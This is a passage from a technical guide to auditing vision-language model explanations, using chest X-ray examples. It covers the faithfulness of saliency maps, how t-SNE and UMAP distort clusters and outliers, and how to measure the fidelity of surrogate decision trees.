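| Attention rollout | 0.101 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.099 |
| Gradient × input | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 |
| TAM | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.073 |

LLaVA-CAM and TAM, the only methods in the list designed for VLMs, barely beat random colours. Ky and colleagues suggest that these methods behave like object detectors, highlighting what a person expects to see. The leading methods are reliably better than random across the whole benchmark, but their margin of 0.029 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.13 between individual cases. This difference can guide the choice of a method, but it gives little evidence about whether one patient's map is right.

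The score can also rank a correct map below an irrelevant one. Model A from the earlier comparison got nearly all of its margin from the word "cough". A map that correctly highlighted that word and the one cloudy patch would score −0.1 when both were hidden, while a map of irrelevant words and patches would score 0. For Model B, which needed both inputs, the correct map would score 1.5. The measure is therefore useful only where an auditor has already found that the model combines its inputs.

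Attention rollout ranked second in this study, but in the deletion tests of *AnswerMap* it did about as well as choosing regions at random. The two studies used different models and questions and measured different things, so neither result refutes the other. The word "faithful" in a product description therefore means little unless the description also names the test.

### Maps that pass

The strongest evidence in favour of attention maps comes from a model that learned during training which parts of an image to attend to. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) added to Qwen3-VL-8B a small network that extracts information from the image for each step of the model's reasoning. In the last stage of training, the system received a reward for correct answers and a smaller one if this network's attention resembled a map from SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with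 text.

They then masked the regions with the most attention on V\* Bench, a set of questions about fine visual details. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. The amount of masking therefore doesn't explain the larger drop, and the highlighted regions were necessary for the answers.

V\* Bench is a favourable setting, though, because when a question is about one small object, any map that finds the object will pass, even one from a separate object detector. A diagnosis may instead depend on a faint pattern across both lungs or on a comparison with the note. Zhu and colleagues also don't report a masking result for a version without the attention reward, so it is unclear whether the reward made the map faithful.

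Attention in ordinary VLMs can pass weaker versions of the test. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) masked the top 30% of image patches in three families of open models, and accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the models need attention to extract information from the image, even though its structure barely predicted whether an answer was correct. But random masking alone lowered the score of Zhu and colleagues' model by 6.1 points, so a fall of this size supports the map only if it is compared with a random control. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) report that a deletion test supports their maps, which add up attention over all heads and layers while a model reads a chart.

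*Saliency-R1* includes a deletion test that compares heat maps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions of photographs. The model's score for its own description is scaled to 100 with the full image and 0 with a blank one. Removing the hottest 5% of pixels lowered the score to 71.0 for the study's own map, 76.4 for AttnLRP, 84.4 for raw attention and 86.2 for Grad-CAM. Unlike raw attention, the study's own map starts from the output, adding up each patch's direct contributions to the logit of the next word. The comparison shows that some methods are better than others at finding important pixels, but it cannot show whether raw attention is better than chance because it includes no random map.

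Averages like these hide large differences between cases. According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues found in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026) that attention is faithful for some inputs and not for others, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. In the deletion tests on TextVQA, removing the regions highlighted by the best map left almost half of the correct answers unchanged. A method that does well on average can therefore still produce an unfaithful map for a particular patient. A hospital can test that patient's map by covering its hottest region and about 20 random regions of the same size and shape, each with grey and then with blur, which takes 43 runs including the original. If covering the hottest region changes the margin no more than covering the random ones does, the hospital should not show the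 radiologist the map as an explanation of that answer.

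## Read a t-SNE plot and check it against the original distances

An auditor tests a t-SNE plot by comparing its dots with the embeddings they represent. Hiding part of one X-ray wouldn't work, because the plot covers a whole collection of cases. To know what to compare, the auditor needs to understand how software places the dots, because t-SNE keeps only some of the information about distances.

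### From distances to dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps. The input is one embedding $x_i$ for each of $n$ patients. For each patient $i$, software turns the distances to all the others into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}.$$

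The closer patient $j$ is to patient $i$, the higher the probability, and $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly it falls with distance. If two other patients are at squared distances of 1 and 4, and $2\sigma_i^2=1$, their weights are $e^{-1}=0.368$ and $e^{-4}=0.018$, which normalize to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The second patient is twice as far away as the first but gets about a twentieth of the first's probability.

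The user doesn't set $\sigma_i$ directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each patient should have. The perplexity of one patient's probabilities is

$$2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_{j}p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i},$$

which equals 30 if 30 other patients share the probability evenly. Software searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives the chosen value. Patients in sparse regions get a larger $\sigma_i$ than patients in crowded ones, so a loose group and a tight group can look equally compact on the plot.

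The software then averages the two directions, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, which makes the values for all pairs add up to 1. Each patient also gets a dot $y_i$ on the plane, and the dots have similarities of their own:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

This formula comes from the t-distribution, which falls much more slowly with distance than the exponential above. With $2\sigma_i^2=1$, two embeddings 3 apart have a weight of $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. On the plane, $1/(1+d^2)$ reaches that value only when the dots are 90 apart. The slow decline makes room for the many points at moderate distances, but it can also stretch a modest gap into a wide one.

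Finally, software moves the dots in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second set of similarities matches the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

A pair with $p=0.01$ and $q=0.001$ adds 0.023 to the total, while a pair with those values reversed subtracts 0.002. Separating true neighbours therefore adds a large penalty, while placing points that aren't neighbours together adds little direct penalty. The process stops at an arrangement that no small movement would improve. There are usually many such arrangements, so the final plot depends on where the dots started.

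UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE released in 2018, links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then arranges the dots by minimising a different measure of mismatch. *Reviewer #2* (2025) compares the two methods and finds that they differ mainly in how they place the dots rather than in how they model the neighbours.

### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Bergam and colleagues work through a case in which they can calculate the best plot exactly. Every patient in a group has the same embedding, and the two groups are 1 apart. The best plot puts them $\sqrt{\exp(1/2\sigma^2)-1}$ apart. With 50 patients in each group, a perplexity of 52 gives a gap of about 10 on the plot, and a perplexity of 67 gives a gap of 3. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so a reader can't judge how different the groups are from the width of the gap.

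Their main result concerns a change to the data that the plot cannot show. Return to the two patients at squared distances of 1 and 4, and add 100 to both, making 101 and 104. The extra factor of $e^{-100}$ appears in every term and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-101}}{e^{-101}+e^{-104}}=\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-4}}\approx0.95.$$

The same cancellation happens for any $\sigma_i$, so the software chooses the same $\sigma_i$. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the dataset therefore leaves the set of possible t-SNE plots unchanged. But the distances to the two patients have gone from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, so the patient who was twice as far away as the other is now only about 1.5% farther away.

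The silhouette score shows what this does to clusters. For one patient, let $a$ be the average distance to the rest of the same group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over all patients. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when there is hardly any separation. A patient with $a=1$ and $b=2$ scores 0.5. If the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, the score is 0.015.

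Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with clusters, there is another whose silhouette score is as small a fraction of the original's as one likes, yet t-SNE gives both the same plots at every perplexity. They also altered real measurements of 2,638 single cells, with 50 numbers for each cell, to make the clusters far weaker. The original and altered data produced plots that are hard to tell apart. The alteration preserved the order of the distances, so each cell kept its nearest neighbours.

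Before running t-SNE, developers often compress embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The cancellation is then no longer exact, but in experiments that included this step, Bergam and colleagues still got similar plots from clusters of very different strength.

### Unstable plots and missing outliers

Nearly identical datasets can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues showed this by starting with 200 points that were all equally far from each other and changing the distances by about 1% in different ways. This follows from the same property. Shrinking any dataset's distances and adding a constant can make them nearly equal without changing the plot, so every plot that t-SNE can produce is also a plot of some dataset with almost no structure.

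They chose those changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary measurement error would rearrange a hospital's plot. The risk of rearrangement is highest when the original distances are nearly equal, which is common for embeddings with many dimensions. An auditor can check for nearly equal distances by drawing a histogram of them.

Adding a single point can also erase the clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared. If $n$ points are all 1 apart, the squared distance from each of them to their average is only $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2n}$. The average is therefore closer to each point than any other point is, and it takes up much of the neighbour probability that previously went to points in the same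 group.

The proof covers only a perplexity of 1, at which each point has one neighbour, but similar damage occurred in experiments at ordinary settings and with 5,000 points. One such point affected UMAP less, though several changed the shape of its clusters. Adding 220 points between the topics in embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. A hospital's data may not contain such points. An auditor can check by counting how often each case appears among the nearest neighbours of the others and rerunning the plot without the cases that appear most often.

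t-SNE plots also tend to hide genuine outliers, for a different reason. The probabilities $p_{j|i}$ add up to 1 for every patient, even one who is far from everybody, so t-SNE has to give that patient some neighbours. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the empty gap around it, divided by the diameter of the rest of the data, or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1. They prove that for large datasets this ratio cannot go much above 3.27 on any t-SNE plot, however extreme the outlier. In their experiments it seldom passed 0.2. They also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA mostly kept the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary ones.

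*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists finding outliers among the tasks that suit the two methods. Part of the disagreement may be over what "outlier" means. By the paper's definition, analysts often look for cases whose group membership is uncertain, such as a dot between two clusters. The evidence favours Bergam and colleagues when the outlier is a patient unlike anyone else in the data, who may matter most in error analysis. Ranking the original distances is a better way to look for such patients.

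### How much any flat plot can keep

Some distortion is unavoidable with any method. Suppose a patient has six neighbours who are not neighbours of each other, and a plot should put neighbours less than 1 cm apart and everyone else at least 1 cm apart. This is impossible on a flat page because at least two of the six dots must lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the patient's dot, which puts them less than 1 cm apart. In hundreds of dimensions, the same arrangement is easily possible.

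Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, turn this into a general result. They describe the data as a graph in which lines connect neighbours, and ask for a threshold $r$ such that

$$\text{neighbours: } \rho(u,v)<r,\qquad \text{others: } \rho(u,v)\ge\alpha r,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance on the plot. With $\alpha=1$, a reader could recover every neighbour from the plot, and a smaller $\alpha$ allows some overlap. They prove that for almost all graphs the number of dimensions needed grows with $\log n$, so no fixed number is enough for every size of dataset. The same is true of data with obvious clusters.

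The result is a weaker objection to a hospital's plot than the phrase "almost all graphs" suggests. The phrase refers mainly to graphs in which a coin toss decides whether two patients are neighbours, so each patient has about half of the others as neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues also cover graphs in which everyone has the same small number of neighbours. For 10,000 patients with 30 neighbours each and $\alpha=1$, their formula gives a minimum of less than two dimensions, which doesn't rule out a flat plot. The theorem shows that perfect plots become impossible as datasets grow, but an auditor still has to measure how inaccurate a particular plot is.

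Researchers disagree about how bad the plots are in practice. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found extensive distortion in plots of single-cell data, which researchers routinely reduce from thousands of dimensions to two. They concluded that the plots are "counter-productive" for exploring biological data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reject the comparison of such plots to forcing data into the shape of an elephant, and argue that the plots do make sense.

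### What the plots are good for

Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) provide the best theoretical support for t-SNE. They proved that if the embeddings form sufficiently well-separated clusters, the plot will show them. As *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025) informally explains, distances within each cluster must be roughly equal, and distances between clusters must be much larger. Long, curved or touching clusters don't meet these conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE poorly represented real datasets that have clusters but fail the conditions. *EmbedOR* also describes the opposite error, in which t-SNE and UMAP break one connected group into pieces.

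These proofs show that strong clusters in the embeddings lead to clusters on the plot. A reader has to infer in the other direction, from clusters on the plot to clusters in the embeddings, and the result about weak clusters shows that this inference can be wrong.

It can also be useful that t-SNE ignores a constant added to all the squared distances. Random noise in every dimension of every embedding adds roughly such a constant, so t-SNE may reveal groups that the noise had obscured. Bergam and colleagues show this with two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances became more nearly equal, but the plot stayed much the same. Readers can't tell from the plot alone whether the constant is noise, so they can't tell whether t-SNE has recovered real clusters or exaggerated weak ones.

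Jeon and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding outliers, similar cases and clusters. They considered both unsuitable for comparing distances between cases or clusters, comparing how dense clusters are, and judging how well a plot separates known classes. Developers often use plots in this last way to explain a model, colouring the dots by diagnosis and presenting the separation as evidence that the model can distinguish the diagnoses.

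Misuse is common partly because nobody asks researchers to justify their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools, and 44% gave no reason for their choice. They also interviewed 12 researchers who use such plots, and several regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

A sensible way to use a t-SNE plot is to form a hypothesis from it and test that hypothesis against other evidence. For example, a small cluster of wrong answers might lead an auditor to open those X-rays and find that they all come from one portable scanner. The scanner records support that finding even if the cluster's shape and position on the plot are meaningless. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise recommends checking any insight from UMAP by experiment. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that researchers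 often use these plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, which can bias their conclusions.

### Images and reports on separate islands

Multimodal embeddings add another problem, called the modality gap. CLIP and similar models have one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Software can then match them by cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. But *Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) showed that images and texts still occupy separate regions of the shared space.

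t-SNE can make the gap look like a complete failure to connect the two inputs. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. An X-ray has a similarity of 0.8 to another patient's X-ray, 0.3 to its own report and 0.2 to someone else's report:

| Compared with | Cosine similarity | Squared distance | Weight if $2\sigma^2=0.1$ |
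| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another X-ray | 0.8 | 0.4 | $e^{-4}$ |
| Its own report | 0.3 | 1.4 | $e^{-14}$ |
| Another report | 0.2 | 1.6 | $e^{-16}$ |

The report's weight is about 22,000 times smaller than the other X-ray's, so the plot will probably show the X-rays in one cluster and the reports in another, without showing which report belongs to which X-ray. Yet the model matches this X-ray correctly, because its own report scores 0.3 and the other report scores 0.2.

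The gap may make no difference to the match at all. Let $u$ be the image's embedding and $t$ a text's, and suppose the gap adds the same vector $g$ to every text. The score, before any rescaling of lengths, is

$$u\cdot(t+g)=u\cdot t+u\cdot g.$$

The last term is the same for every report, so it doesn't affect which report ranks first. Conversely, the two clusters may merge if a developer subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and does the same for text, but that wouldn't show that the model matches the pairs correctly. An auditor can measure the gap by computing the distance between the two averages in the original space. To find out whether the model connects images with text, the auditor should count how often an X-ray's own report ranks first.

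### Colours and preprocessing

t-SNE and UMAP don't normally use labels, so the colours on a plot are the developer's choice. The same dots can support several stories. Imagine a plot with 250 images from each of the two hospital systems in the study by Zech and colleagues, where the pneumonia rates were 34.2% and 1.2%, and suppose that the two systems form separate islands. About 86 of the pneumonia cases would be on one island and 3 on the other. If the developer colours the dots by diagnosis, 97% of the pneumonia cases are on the same island, and the plot seems to show that the model recognises the disease. Colouring by hospital gives a much better explanation. Within the larger group of cases, the auditor should check whether pneumonia patients are any closer to each other than to healthy patients from the same hospital.

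Colours can also mislead outside medicine. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) discusses a UMAP plot from a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The plot's creators coloured the dots by self-reported race, and the dots seemed to form clearly defined groups. Critics objected that the plot falsely implied race is biologically determined.

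Preprocessing can even build the labels into the positions. *InfoCIR* (Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for searching with a picture and text together, such as a green apple and the words "a red apple". The tool ranks images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings and shows them on a UMAP plot. In the raw embeddings, classes overlapped because images also grouped by artistic style. Before plotting, the tool therefore keeps the dimensions that best distinguish the classes, moves each embedding closer to a typical example of its class, and separates out more of the style, which makes the classes look clearer.

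Dravilas and colleagues say that this preprocessing step serves the visualisation, and they warn users not to read the distances literally. But the plot no longer shows the space where the search takes place. A user who sees a clean cluster of apples might conclude that the model distinguishes apples well, although the preprocessing helped create the cluster. An auditor should ask for a plot of the embeddings as the model uses them and a list of every step applied before plotting.

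### Checks against the original embeddings

An auditor needs the embeddings and the code that produced the plot. The simplest check is to rerun the code with perhaps ten random seeds (numbers that determine the starting positions) at each of several perplexities, such as 5, 30 and 50. A cluster that appears in only some of the plots is weak evidence. Jeon and colleagues report that some experts recommend starting from a PCA layout. If the software does this, changing the seed may have little effect, so the auditor should also try random starts.

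Clusters that appear in every run can also be false. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On a simple dataset of circles, the number of apparent clusters changed between runs. On points from a single round cloud with no clusters, the runs were almost identical and all showed the same false dense and sparse areas, so repetition alone would have made an analyst more confident in a false pattern.

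The study therefore adds a little noise to the data, or leaves some of it out, before each run. It then rotates and scales the plots to line them up and takes the median position of each point. An ellipse around each point can also show the range of its positions. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced false patterns with little effect on most measures of quality, while larger amounts damaged the local detail. The experiments used only UMAP at its default settings, so the right amount of noise for t-SNE is uncertain.

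As a control, the auditor can shuffle each dimension of the embeddings separately across patients and plot the result. Shuffling keeps the range of each dimension but destroys the combinations of values that make patients alike. If the shuffled data produces islands as convincing as the original ones, the original islands are not evidence of groups.

To measure how well the plot keeps neighbours, the auditor takes a patient's $r$ nearest neighbours in the original space and the $k$ nearest dots on the plot, and counts how many patients are in both sets:

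$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{number in both}}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{number in both}}{r}.$$

If the 20 nearest dots include 8 of a patient's 10 true neighbours, the precision is 40% and the recall is 80%. Most of the apparent neighbours are wrong, but few of the real ones are missing. With 2,000 patients, randomly placed dots would give a precision of about 0.5%, so a plot can be far better than chance and still mislead someone who compares individual dots. Precision and recall are always equal if $k=r$, so the auditor should use different values for $k$ and $r$ or report a single overlap.

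van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, use the same two words for something else. Their precision is the share of a patient's neighbour probability that goes to patients with the same label, and their recall is the share of patients with that label who count as neighbours. Both come from the stage before any dots exist. If neighbours mostly share a diagnosis but the plot mixes the diagnoses, the fault is in the placement of the dots. If neighbours don't share a diagnosis, no placement based on them can be expected to show the groups.

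Neighbour measures cannot detect exaggerated clusters. In the single-cell example, the original and altered versions had the same order of distances, so a given plot would get the same precision and recall for both. The auditor therefore also has to compute a cluster score, such as the silhouette, in the original space. Comparing this score with the score after shuffling the labels shows whether any separation is more than chance. Shuffling within each hospital keeps differences between hospitals from affecting the comparison.

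| What a reader sees on the plot | What to check in the original embeddings |
| --- | --- |
| Two patients are alike | Whether each is among the other's nearest neighbours |
| Two groups are clearly separate | The silhouette score, with shuffled labels for comparison |
| Group A is closer to B than to C | The average distances between the groups |
| One group is unusually tight | The average distance within each group |
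| There are no unusual patients | Each patient's distance to the nearest few others |

Distances are also meaningful only in relation to the model, so if a model compares embeddings by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, the auditor should use cosine similarity in these checks and in the plot.

### From representation to decision

Suppose a plot passes every check. It then shows correctly which patients have similar embeddings, but it still doesn't show what produced the model's answers. Take a model that represents each patient with just two numbers, so that a plot needs no t-SNE and has no distortion. One number is 10 for cloudy lungs and 0 for clear ones. The other is 1 if the note mentions a cough and 0 if it doesn't. The answer margin is

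$$m=4\times\text{cough}-2.$$

The plot shows two distant clusters, one of patients with cloudy lungs and one of patients with clear lungs. Each cluster contains two small groups only 1 apart, one with a cough and one without. Adding or removing the cough changes the margin by 4, while switching between cloudy and clear lungs leaves it unchanged. The model therefore decides by the cough, although a reader of the plot would naturally conclude that it decides by the lungs.

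The absence of clusters is equally weak evidence, because a model can depend completely on a difference that barely affects the distances. Suppose each embedding contains 1,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the averages for sick and healthy patients differ in only one of them, by 6. Typical distances are about 44.7 within a group and 45.1 between groups, so the silhouette score is about 0.01. But a final layer that uses only that number could separate the groups with 99.9% accuracy.

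In a VLM, a plot of the image encoder's output cannot explain how the model combined an X-ray with a note, because the encoder processes the X-ray before the model combines them. Model A and Model B from the earlier comparison could have the same image encoder and therefore identical plots, although A gets its answer almost entirely from the note and B needs both inputs. Embeddings from the last layer of the language model are closer to the decision. But if a developer colours them by the model's own answers, some separation is almost guaranteed, since the model computes its answers from those embeddings. If a classifier can predict from the embeddings whether an answer is correct, they contain that information, but the model may not have used it.

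To test whether a difference between clusters affects the answer, an auditor with access to the model's internals can change it. Let $\bar z_A$ and $\bar z_B$ be the average embeddings of two clusters at some layer. The auditor takes a patient from cluster A with embedding $z$, runs the remaining layers $g$ on the shifted version, and records

$$g(z+\bar z_B-\bar z_A)-g(z).$$

If the answer margin barely changes, that difference between the clusters had little effect on this answer. If it changes a lot, the auditor should compare the result with shifts of the same length in random directions, since any large enough shift may disrupt the model. A shifted embedding can also be unlike anything the later layers received in training, as can an X-ray with a grey square on it. Inserting the actual embedding of a patient from cluster B avoids this mismatch with training, but it also changes everything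 else the embedding encodes about the patient.

Without such access, the auditor can change the input and look at the output. Dravilas and colleagues' search tool charts how each image's rank changes with the wording, next to its UMAP plot. In their example, replacing "a red apple" with "crimson apple" moves the picture the user wanted from rank 12 to rank 2. This change in rank shows the effect of the wording on the search, whereas the compact cluster that the new results form on the plot suggests that they resemble each other.

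## Fit a decision tree to the model and measure what it misses

A surrogate tree is at least fitted to the model's answers. But it is a separate model and may reach those answers in a different way, so an auditor has to measure how often the two agree and examine the cases where they don't.

### Train the tree on the model's answers

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from the responses. They report that the trees agreed closely with the networks and were simple enough to understand. The method needs only inputs and predictions, as *DeforestVis* (2023) notes, so a hospital can fit a tree to a closed commercial model.

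The auditor might run the pneumonia model on 3,000 past cases and record its answers. Each case also needs a row in a table of features, such as the patient's age and whether the note mentions a cough. The auditor then trains the tree on 2,000 of the rows, using the model's answers as labels, and keeps the other 1,000 for testing.

To choose a question, the software usually compares how mixed the answers are before and after each possible split. A common measure is the Gini impurity of a group,

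$$G=1-\sum_c p_c^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the group with answer $c$. It is 0 if all the answers are the same and 0.5 if "yes" and "no" are equally common. Suppose the model reports pneumonia in 150 of 1,000 cases, so $G=1-0.15^2-0.85^2=0.255$. The note mentions a cough in 200 cases, and the model reports pneumonia in 125 of them. It also reports pneumonia in 25 of the other 800. The two groups have impurities of 0.469 and 0.061, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.142. The software tries every available question, keeps the one with the lowest average, and repeats the search within each group.

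Without a limit, the search can continue until each leaf (an end point of the tree) contains only a few cases. The developer therefore limits the depth, which is the largest number of questions that any case has to pass through. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves. The auditor then computes the tree's fidelity on $n$ new cases:

$$F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[g(z_i)=f(x_i)].$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for case $i$, and $g(z_i)$ is the tree's output for that case's row of features. The cases must be new because a deep tree can memorise the ones it was fitted to.

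### The tree can only ask about features with names

A loan model may receive an applicant's income as a number, so a tree can split on income too. A VLM receives pixels and words. A tree could split on whether one pixel in a medical image is bright, but that pixel shows a different part of the body whenever the patient stands slightly differently. Somebody has to supply more meaningful features, and every way of doing so has a drawback.

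| Feature | Example of a question | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept that a person or another model has labelled | Is the lower left lung cloudy? | The model may not use the concept, and the labels may be wrong |
| Metadata | Does the X-ray come from a portable scanner? | The model never receives this fact and can at most infer it |
| Dimension of the embedding | Is dimension 412 above 0.3? | The model computes with this number, but nobody knows what it represents |
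| Segment of the image | Is segment 7 visible? | The question makes sense for only one image |

A tree also cannot split on a feature that is missing from the table. Suppose the model relies on a metal token in the corner of the X-ray, like the one Zech and colleagues noticed, and the table doesn't record it. If the hospital that uses the token treats older patients, the tree may split on age. That split would raise the tree's fidelity, although the model might give the same answer whatever the patient's age.

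When a model takes two inputs, the tree can attribute the model's decisions to the wrong one. Suppose the model ignores the X-ray and reports pneumonia in the 150 of 1,000 cases whose notes describe a cough in any wording. The developer's feature searches only for the exact word "cough", which appears in 70 of those notes and no others. A radiologist has also labelled the lungs as cloudy in 125 of the 150 cases and in 25 of the rest. Splitting on the word leaves an average impurity of 0.146, while splitting on cloudy lungs leaves 0.090, so the software chooses the lungs because the radiologist's labels match the model's answers more closely than the word search does. This split agrees with the model in 95% of cases. A reader would conclude that the model decides by the X-ray, but replacing the X-ray would never change its answer.

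Few surrogate trees seem to have been published for models that take both an image and a text. *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes decision trees as a common kind of surrogate in general. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (2024) comes close to the multimodal case, but it explains vision models. Its method builds a tree of descriptions with help from a language model, gathers matching images, runs them through the vision model and attaches the resulting embeddings to the tree. Because the wording comes from the language model, it is readable but may name attributes that the vision model does not distinguish. Anyone who presents a surrogate tree for a VLM therefore has little published evidence to rely on and needs to supply their own.

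### What 90% fidelity means

In the first example, suppose the 1,000 new cases divide in the same proportions as before. A tree that asks only about the cough reports pneumonia in 200 cases. It agrees with the model on 125 of these and on 775 of the rest, so its fidelity is 90%. But the model answers "no pneumonia" in 850 cases, so a tree with one leaf that always says "no" has a fidelity of 85% without asking anything. The auditor should report how much of the remaining distance the larger tree covers:

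$$\frac{F-F_0}{1-F_0}=\frac{0.90-0.85}{1-0.85}=\frac13.$$

$F_0$ is the fidelity of the one-leaf tree. Even the 90% is uncertain if there are few test cases. With 1,000 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points, but with 100 it is about 6, which is more than the gap between the two trees.

How well the same tree matches the model also depends on the answer. The tree predicts pneumonia in 83% of the cases where the model does, but the model predicts it in only 63% of the cases where the tree does. A doctor who wants to know why the model predicted pneumonia should see these two figures instead of an average that mostly reflects healthy patients.

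A tree can also have high fidelity and be useless for finding the model's errors. Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 cases, and the tree disagrees with it on exactly those cases. Because there are only two possible answers, the tree is right every time. It has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy, but it reproduces none of the model's errors. Another tree could repeat all 100 errors and disagree on 100 cases that the model got right. It would also have 90% fidelity, and only 80% accuracy, but it would be far more useful for studying the errors.

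The tree could realistically be more accurate than the model. If the model fails on images from a portable scanner and the table doesn't record the scanner, the tree can't separate those cases and will treat them like the others. An auditor who has the true diagnoses should therefore calculate fidelity separately for the cases the model got wrong.

### Fidelity in published experiments

*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) reports fidelity between 0.876 and 0.910 on six datasets. These networks were unusually easy to imitate because Wu and colleagues had trained them to be. During training, they fitted trees to the network's answers within separate groups of cases, such as patients at different levels of risk, and penalized the network for groups whose trees needed many questions. This pushed the network towards behaviour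 that small trees can reproduce.

Wu and colleagues also tried a toy problem with noisy labels. Trees that imitated an ordinary network needed an average of 17.9 questions per case, compared with 8.2 for a network trained with their preferred penalty. The penalized network was also more accurate on new cases, at 93% against 83%. So the penalty can help when a network would otherwise fit noise, but the result also shows how large a tree may have to be for a network trained without it. They used small networks and mostly tables of numbers, so their figures don't indicate how well a surrogate of a VLM will do.

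They don't report what a one-leaf tree would have scored, and neither does *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023). That paper fitted trees of depth 3 to four models that predict from census data whether a person has a high income. Fidelity was 0.856 for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), 0.865 for a neural network, 0.876 for XGBoost (which also combines trees), and 0.895 for logistic regression (a simple additive model).

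In the standard version of this dataset, called Adult, about 24% of people have a high income. Together with the accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms) that Munoz and colleagues report, this implies that the models predicted a high income for about a fifth of people. A one-leaf tree, which predicts a low income for everyone, would then have a fidelity of about 0.79 or 0.80. Measured from this rough baseline, the four surrogates closed only about a third to a half of the gap to perfect fidelity. Wu and colleagues' figure for the same dataset was 0.910, which would close a little over half of the gap if their network predicted high incomes equally often.

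Deeper trees usually match the model more closely, but they are harder to read. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, point out that a tree imitating a complex model may have to grow too large to serve its purpose. A developer should therefore report fidelity at several depths. If fidelity rises from 90% at depth 3 to 97% at depth 12, a developer who presents only the depth-3 tree leaves out much of what the model does.

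### The missing part may be what makes the model good

Wu and colleagues consider a fidelity of 1 undesirable, because a network should be able to differ from the tree on difficult cases. That is reasonable for the network, but it makes the tree less useful as an explanation. Difficult cases are where a complex model is most likely to justify its added complexity, and where a doctor is most likely to want an explanation.

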